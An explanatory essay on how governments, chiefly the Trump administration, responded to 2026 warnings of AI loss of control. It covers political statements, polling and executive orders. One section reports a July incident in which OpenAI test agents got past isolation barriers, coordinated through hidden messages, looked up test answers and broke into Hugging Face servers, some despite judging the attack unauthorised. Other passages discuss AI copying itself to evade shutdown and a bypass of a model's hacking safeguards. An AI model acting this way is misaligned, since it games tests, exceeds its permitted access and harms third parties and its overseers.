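# How governments answered warnings of AI catastrophe in 2026: the United States, China and BRICS

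## The warnings that governments were asked to answer

In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies warned publicly that advanced AI could escape human control or kill everyone, and they asked governments to act. The warnings peaked in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, on 8 September. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down and on governments to help it do so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, agreed with him the same day. Governments mostly did not agree. President Trump called the fear a hoax, Chinese state media called the slowdown proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the leaders of the BRICS countries, meeting in New Delhi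 that weekend, adopted a declaration that described AI mainly as an economic opportunity.

### Terms, and three dangers that politicians merge

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. It is one way an existential catastrophe could happen, though a contained case might do only limited damage. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Pacing means deliberately slowing the gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause would stop development, at least for a while. Much of the argument in 2026 was misdirected because people responded to proposals for pacing by attacking a pause.

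Amodei names three kinds of risk: AI systems may escape human control, people may use them for hacking or bioterrorism, and the economy may suffer a severe shock. These risks differ in who or what causes the harm, so they call for different government responses. In a takeover, the AI system itself is the adversary, and humanity may go extinct. The remedies are alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and a reliable way to shut the systems down. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, a person usually uses a working AI system against a victim. The attack can cost a fortune without threatening human survival, and governments can respond with patching, policing and limits on who may use the strongest models. Economic disruption can happen without malice or malfunction. The AI does what its owners want, other people lose their jobs, and the officials who run taxes, training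 and welfare have to deal with the results. Heavy spending on cyber-defence therefore doesn't answer the takeover warning, though a government that dismisses that warning may still be doing useful work against hackers.

Warnings about people misusing AI overlap with warnings about rogue AI. The economics blogger Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses, and thinks it may hardly matter whether a doomsday cult or a rogue AI agent releases them. The incident that set off the alarm of 2026 was also a mixed case, a cyberattack that no human had ordered.

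### What governments had already signed

Many governments had already acknowledged the risk of AI catastrophe in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States and China signed, as did Brazil, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, which are all BRICS members today. The signatories saw in the most capable models a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of risk. The declaration is not binding and does not mention extinction, but it plainly covers loss of control. Later summits moved away from these risks. The leaders' statement at the Paris summit of February 2025 focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United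 States and Britain declined to sign it. In response to the Paris meeting, Anthropic urged governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help measure security risks, with outside evaluators taking part. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had "Impact" in its name and put access and development first.

BRICS is a forum in which large developing and emerging economies coordinate their positions. It is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. It has no founding treaty and cannot bind its members. Its leaders adopt declarations by consensus, so a declaration includes only what no member would block, which can be much less than any one member believes.

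### The July incident and the open letter

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The company had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents got around the barriers, left one another messages on a shared internal server, divided up the work and searched outside for the test's answers. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production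 servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

OpenAI attributes most of the agents' behavior to reward hacking, which is cheating to get a better score. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept breaking into systems because they had read online that the grader would also check their method. The extra intrusions did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method.

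It is some comfort that the causes were specific faults in training and testing, which a company can repair. But ordinary training for high scores had produced agents that attacked strangers, and some of them went ahead after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. OpenAI staff had also seen an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in early July never learned the significance of this. The episode meets half the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their makers' intentions, but their makers stopped them once they noticed. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also found their own models hacking real systems during tests.

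Altman was shaken, and said soon afterwards that it might be necessary to pace AI development while society hardened itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They saw "a real risk" that progress would speed up until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need.

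The letter had 1,224 signatures at the start, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. About 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, by one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, but the share was much higher among senior people. The signatories held different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race that people can survive only by coordinating to slow down, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wanted to make sure that slowing down was an option.

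That breadth had a drawback. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the commute. Mowshowitz thought the letter was deliberately vague and was right to be, because the vagueness let people sign who agreed on the preparation and little else.

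Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, break the letter into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good answer to the danger. A government can reject any of the three. If it rejects the first, it is making a forecast that events could refute, and if it rejects only the third, it still faces the danger. Fist and Khan are unsure how far the claims hold but still favour preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the fears prove overblown.

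### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

Huamani (2026) reported that Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently on the team that carries out the first and largest stage of training. He announced his resignation in a series of posts on X, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". He worried about AI that improves itself, which he expected to yield "superhuman systems that can hack anything" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day.

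Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, although people who dislike such warnings often offer it. They reason that a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Coxon left two months before any of his equity vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is close to proof that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. His posts offered a judgement about where the race was heading more than new evidence.

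The estimate that circulated with the story, a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, came from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Some of the press, including The Indian Express in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, wrongly attributed it to Coxon, the researcher who had just quit. The error matters because Hubinger's job is to work on the problem that the number describes.

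AI has caused no past extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so the 10% is an informed person's judgement, and other informed people give very different ones. Soares describes the experts as split between those who say 2 to 20% and those who say 90% or more, which leaves out the researchers who think the risk negligible. Hubinger's figure is a guess about everyone's AI systems over ten years, whereas Anthropic's official risk report of August covers only the company's own. In that report, as The Indian Express noted, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger of its models going out of control from "very low" to "low". Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the risk is 1%, which no aviation regulator would accept when licensing an aircraft.

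### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models speeds up the making of the next, their capabilities can grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them.

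His other reason is the July incident. He extrapolates from it that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's were, would do more damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The damage would keep growing if capability rose without guardrails.

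The botnet is a very large cyber-disaster, but it falls far short of extinction. The argument from one to the other assumes that misalignment stays the same while capability grows. That assumption is open to doubt, because OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour to identifiable causes and changed its training, and defenders will have better AI too. But OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that fed into the main model involved, and it expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. OpenAI's changes to its own training would not fix those models. The 6 to 12 months are best read as a worry, which is Amodei's own word, rather than a measurement.

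Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In 2023 Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks the pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study; he compares it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Present models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study these failures. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists the four uses Amodei has in mind for the time: better-run operations such as monitoring and secure test environments, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing. The plan depends on this work making models safer in the time available,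 and a delay would help less than he hopes if the work goes slowly or needs the next generation of models to study.

### The three steps of the plan

Amodei's first step is for each frontier developer to give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. He gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and investigated the July incident. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier developers.

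The step is meant to address a weakness that he concedes, which is that Anthropic decides what goes into the hundreds of pages it publishes about its models. Under the arrangement that Ball describes, reviewers get desks, badges and laptops, and may publish findings without the company's editorial control. Critics still doubt their independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points to funding links between METR and people close to Anthropic, and to the $1 billion over five years that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates for that much income has a reason to avoid displeasing it, even if its contract lets it publish freely.

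The next step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants a narrow waiver from the US government. He considers regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those that would never volunteer. The American Conservative objects that rules a rich company can afford may ruin a small one, and that the firms asking for permission to coordinate already lead the field. This objection has force, though it doesn't address whether the danger is real, and a well-drafted waiver that covered only safety limits could meet part of it.

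In the last, global step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance, while keeping up the pressure on chips and model copying that Beijing objected to. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a ladder of four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the bottom to a full pause at the top. One proposal is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles. The newspaper's columnist points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Amodei does not claim to have solved this problem. He says that the steps need not come strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

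Altman expressed support and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" and reshared his own 2023 warning, as Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported, but neither post committed his company to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. By then, OpenAI had held up training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run reportedly remained on hold.

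In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", so he seems reluctant to take the highest step in his September proposal.

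## How President Trump and his advisers rejected the warnings

President Trump's answer to the warnings hardened over five days in September. On Thursday, September 10, two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked him as he was leaving Dallas whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He worried instead that America might not "win AI", and said it led China by about a year, as Mason reported in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). That week he also told a reporter that it was "going to be fine", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'*. He explained, "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom."

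Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. He was watching the Irish Open golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he was willing to consider unspecified guardrails and that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Later that day he denied that he was downplaying the risks. He repeated the slogan online in capitals on Monday, which may be why some reports misdate it.

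On Monday the 14th Trump dropped most of the qualifications. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) counts nine posts that day, several of them about AI. He wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", no different from the Russia investigation or his two impeachments. He called himself "the Hoax Buster", said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

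The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and he suggested that opponents of AI were serving "political people" or China. The setting was friendly to Trump, as David Sacks, an investor who advises him on AI, co-hosts the podcast behind the summit (Stanciuc, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, 2026). Trump still conceded that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, but added that this didn't mean stopping an industry. Financial Express (2026) took his remark about being careful to refer to data centres.

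Vice President JD Vance was calmer. He told reporters on Monday that Americans should not be afraid and that the government was paying attention. But he said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" and called their request a potential "Trojan horse", as The Indian Express (2026) reported.

### Is the danger invented?

Trump called the warnings a hoax, which would mean that the people giving them know they are false or are being deceived. He offered no evidence of either. His longest post said that President Xi of China had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that Google wanted to build in Finland because permits were too hard to get in America. Even if true, neither claim would show whether AI is dangerous. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) points out that Trump did not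 say where Xi had made the announcement and cited no statement from Google about permits, although the company had just announced a €13 billion investment in Finnish data centres.

Trump also wrote that the people who predict disaster from AI are the same people who predicted it from climate change. They are mostly different people; the September warnings came from the heads of AI companies and from their own researchers. The comparison also weakens his argument, because scientists have measured the warming and traced it to human emissions. Even RedState's *Trump* (2026), which supports the posts, acknowledges that man-made climate change is "not entirely a hoax". The case for worry also rests partly on something that has already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing incident.

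Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave reporters a milder version of Trump's claim on 15 September. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying that Trump means "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", as the media and social media lead everyone to expect when they work themselves up about a catastrophe. Johnson's version replaces an accusation of fraud with a forecast, which is much easier to defend. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, presumably thinks the forecast is more likely than not to be right. He and Johnson disagree about whether the remaining risk is worth acting on, which Johnson's version doesn't address.

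RedState's writer adds that doomsayers are generally wrong. This is a fair rule of thumb for predictions of disaster, but it's less useful for extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find that every earlier prediction of extinction failed, however likely extinction was at the time.

### The "little gear" and the strong president

People could stop the machines only if they noticed that something had gone wrong, knew where the system was running, had a way to shut it down, and decided to use it in time. Trump didn't describe a way to shut it down. In comments to CBS News that the Los Angeles Times quotes, Coxon said that an AI is only code and could copy itself to other computers before anyone unplugged the original. He imagined 10,000 copies cooperating.

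The July incident partly supports each of them. OpenAI stopped its agents, but only after they had left the test environment, where a switch is easiest to use, and were running code on another company's servers. Coxon's self-copying swarm would be a further step, and a difficult one, because a frontier model needs many scarce, powerful chips and so could run undetected in fewer places than an ordinary virus. A shutdown might well work if somebody prepares it beforehand. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, proposes a federal "kill switch" for such emergencies. As of mid-September, the White House had not formally commented on the bill.

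Trump's boast about a strong president had some basis. He wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies and had stopped "Dario (Anthropic!)" from doing bad or potentially bad things. His administration had in fact briefly banned one of Anthropic's models, so he could point to a case of a president acting fast against a leading company. But claiming credit for restraining dangerous companies is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax. He could reply that he was guarding against hackers and never believed in robot armies. That would explain the ban, but it would not answer the warning about an AI takeover.

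A safeguard that depends on one president's qualities lasts only as long as his term, and he has to know when to step in. Joe Benton, who worked on alignment at Anthropic and announced his resignation on 11 September, warned that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". Criminal law mostly punishes harm after it has happened, which would be too late if the harm is extinction. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that it wasn't clear the president understood the technology. The source is anonymous and has interests of their own, but the phrase "a little gear" does not rebut the criticism. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared the country's position to driving on a wet road at night without headlights.

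### Whose motives?

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to raise suspicion, but if the rules really would ruin the companies, asking for them is a sign of sincerity. Vance's "Trojan horse" implies instead that the companies expect to gain, presumably by shaping the rules to suit themselves. Trump and Vance can't both be right, and Vance has the better argument. It is close to The American Conservative's objection to Amodei's plan, and it is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules themselves.

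Sacks goes further than Vance. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he has described alarm about AI as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and as the September warnings spread, he and his co-hosts suggested a coordinated "psyop" (a campaign of psychological manipulation) tied to the election season and the rise of open-source AI. Democrats did see a political opportunity in the warnings. Barack Obama urged the party to campaign on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, insisted that the danger was real and called for immediate action. But politicians exploit real dangers too, so this doesn't show that the warnings were a plot. A Democratic plot would also be unlikely to include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, who headlined a Washington forum for stricter AI rules alongside the left-wing senator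 Bernie Sanders. Sanders called the president's ignorance of the issue "truly embarrassing", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, which also describes the forum.

In a post answering Amodei and the others, Sacks made a point that was more awkward for the companies. He wrote that they set the pace themselves, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". The Indian Express paraphrases Altman as saying that competition between companies should never come before safety, and that working with other countries on the problem would take government help. His first point is consistent with much of Sacks's challenge. A company that thinks its next model might kill everyone doesn't need a law before it stops, and a reckless rival is no excuse for continuing. His second point shows the limit of the challenge,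 because one company's restraint doesn't bind anyone else. Even the agreement Sacks recommends may need the antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for.

The sceptics' motives are open to suspicion too. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that the president's 2026 financial disclosures show he has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. AI-related shares fell on the Monday of the posts as investors considered a possible slowdown. Huang had suggested the week before that alarm about AI and cybersecurity helps the security industry sell its products, but his own company would lose sales if AI development slowed. These interests don't prove either side wrong. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, trusts nothing the "self-interested billionaires"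 say, yet thinks people should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous, and wants strict regulation. That position is reasonable because the billionaires are warning about their own products.

### Would a slowdown help China?

This is the only argument that Trump made on all three days. It depends on two assumptions: that China would not slow down if America did, and that winning would bring safety, or at least no extra danger. He supported the first with his own estimate of the lead and the unsourced remark about Xi, and the second with only a slogan.

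Coxon, who fears the race itself, told interviewers that he hoped for "mutual slowing", because Chinese developers are building the same technology and face the same problem. He may underestimate how hard that would be. Still, his reply shows a weakness in the slogan, since it doesn't much matter which country first builds a system that nobody can control. Trump also claimed that only China was happy about the alarm, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese state media's scorn for the slowdown proposal.

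### Huang's better argument

Huang agreed with the president on the phone, but he made a more careful case on the same stage. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said people should take whistleblowers' warnings seriously. He rejected the prediction that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

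Huang's position is a serious one, and it can be taken further than he took it without believing that anyone is lying. Employees can testify to what their company is doing, but they have no special knowledge of the future. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, no accepted theory yields a probability for one, and experts' estimates vary too widely to count as measurements. On this view, governments should deal with what they can see, such as break-ins and misuse, and shouldn't restrain a whole industry because of a number somebody posted on X.

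"The robots will not be taking over" is also a prediction, and Huang has no better method for reaching a figure near zero than Hubinger has for reaching 10%. When nobody can calculate the odds, the decision depends heavily on how bad each mistake would be, and people can recover from needless delay. Those who think delay would let China dominate the world will dispute this, which is why the race matters so much to the sceptics. Huang's remedy is also weak. He said that companies could pause or pace themselves "if they feel that their company is out of control", without any government telling them to. That relies on companies recognising a problem in time, and OpenAI's staff saw an agent on the internet in May but did not feel that anything was out of control until July.

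### From optimism to conspiracy

Trump had opposed most AI regulation since returning to office. He cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety and introduced rules of his own only in June 2026. Until September, he argued mostly on economic grounds. In an NBC interview in February, he recalled that people had expected the internet and robots to kill jobs, and concluded, "And you end up, if you're smart, doing great." Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), which quotes him, describes the administration as wanting to stay ahead of China and embrace innovation. Opponents could answer these arguments with evidence about jobs or accidents.

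The September posts made such an argument much harder to support. Basu observes that Trump grouped AI safety with other things he has called hoaxes, including the Epstein files and the affordability crisis. Basu also observes that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" and predicted that the public would soon learn that the critics worked for people who did not have America's interests at heart. He ended one post with a threat: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!"

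Trump's claim that the risk is a hoax probably matters more than the weakness of the arguments, because it makes it harder for him to change his mind after the next incident. He would have to admit that he was wrong about his enemies as well as the risk. His threat to leakers also targets the people best placed to tell the government what is happening inside the companies. Johnson and Vance did not fully share his position. On the day of the Doonbeg remarks, Johnson said that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", and Vance wanted careful rules rather than rushed ones.

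### What voters thought

Before September, Republicans viewed AI more favorably than Democrats did, but many Republicans feared losing control of it. In an NBC News poll that Newsmax reported in March, Republicans split evenly, with 33% positive about AI and 33% negative, while Democrats were 20% positive and 56% negative. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* covers a survey from around the start of March in which 52% of voters, including 58% of Republicans and 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reports that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said at the start of June that AI was advancing too quickly. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned in May, 77% of Republican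 voters supported government testing of advanced AI before release, though they were told in the question that Trump was considering the idea, which probably raised support.

In a Politico poll taken from 13 to 15 September, while Trump was posting, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) splits the answers by 2024 vote. By its figures, a total of 61% on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk, including 17% on each side who thought destruction almost certain. On the right, 44% wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted to continue it.

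By October the parties seemed to have moved apart. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast. The gap had grown from 5 points in June to roughly 25. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes another October poll, in which 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction. Some Republicans seem to have followed their president. The evidence is weak, because different pollsters asked different questions, and as late as mid-September CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views did not closely follow party.

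Trump may have changed some of his voters' minds about the danger, but he did not win them over to his policy. In the poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 54% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. While 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, only 49% of other Republicans and 30% of the public did. Most voters did not share his priorities either. In Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), two-thirds put safe use ahead of competition with China. Most of the CBS News respondents wanted AI to slow down, but also wanted America to develop it faster than China.

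Trump could reject the warnings at little political risk because few people voted on the issue, at least before the summer. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll from around the start of June in which 27% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### After the posts

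Trump became friendlier towards the companies in late September. On Sunday 27 September he had dinner with Amodei, whom he had mocked two weeks earlier. *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he still opposed any slowdown afterwards and argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States. Around the same time he met technology leaders at the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In October the Associated Press still described him as resisting a slowdown because of China. A change of mind by early December can't be ruled out, but the clearest evidence, from September and October, shows that he was willing to make deals with the companies but not to slow them down.

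## What the US government did about dangerous AI

The Trump administration acted on AI several times in 2026, nearly always because of hacking, and usually by asking companies rather than ordering them. Trump's posts are a poor guide to his policy, since he called the fear of AI a hoax three months after his government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models from all customers worldwide.

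### From Biden's order to the New Delhi summit

Trump cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had required companies to share safety test results with the government, though the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes even this as light-touch. Trump replaced it with a commitment to "sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership*, 2025). The next month Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

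The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with over 100 instructions to federal agencies. Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) lists the three orders that came with it, on buying politically neutral models, building data centres faster and exporting American AI. The plan recommended research on interpretability and control, and government testing of frontier models for security risks, but it imposed no requirements on developers.

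At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke in favour of "the rejection of global governance" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, but it signed this summit's declaration, along with more than 80 countries (MeriTalk, *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards*, 2026). Signing was easy because the declaration favours "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk notes was already roughly the administration's position.

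### The June order

The government's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had "spooked the federal government". When Anthropic wanted to let more companies use the model to find flaws in their software, the White House refused. Anthropic complied, though Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the White House had the legal authority to intervene. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI business, had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release.

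According to Tech Policy Press, some officials were publicly talking about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. But on 21 May Trump abruptly cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Sacks and Musk had lobbied against the order. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, which allows the government up to 30 days with a new model before the developer shares it with others, down from up to 90 in the draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

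Under Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. Trump also told federal agencies to strengthen their own networks, the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

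The order binds federal agencies but is voluntary for companies. Trump probably could not have made it mandatory for them. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without new legislation or an existing statute, and the order invokes no such statute.

It also covers only one danger, hacking. A model that could help design a biological virus, or that deceived its testers, would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's internal tests. The section on prosecution also fits that attack poorly, because nobody had told the agents to break in.

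The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). He had not done so by 13 October, when Conner pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

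### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump promised that there would be no licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and switched both models off for everyone that evening because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

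The government was worried about misuse. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from doing certain hacking tasks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed with it in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", but the government published no evidence that would settle the dispute.

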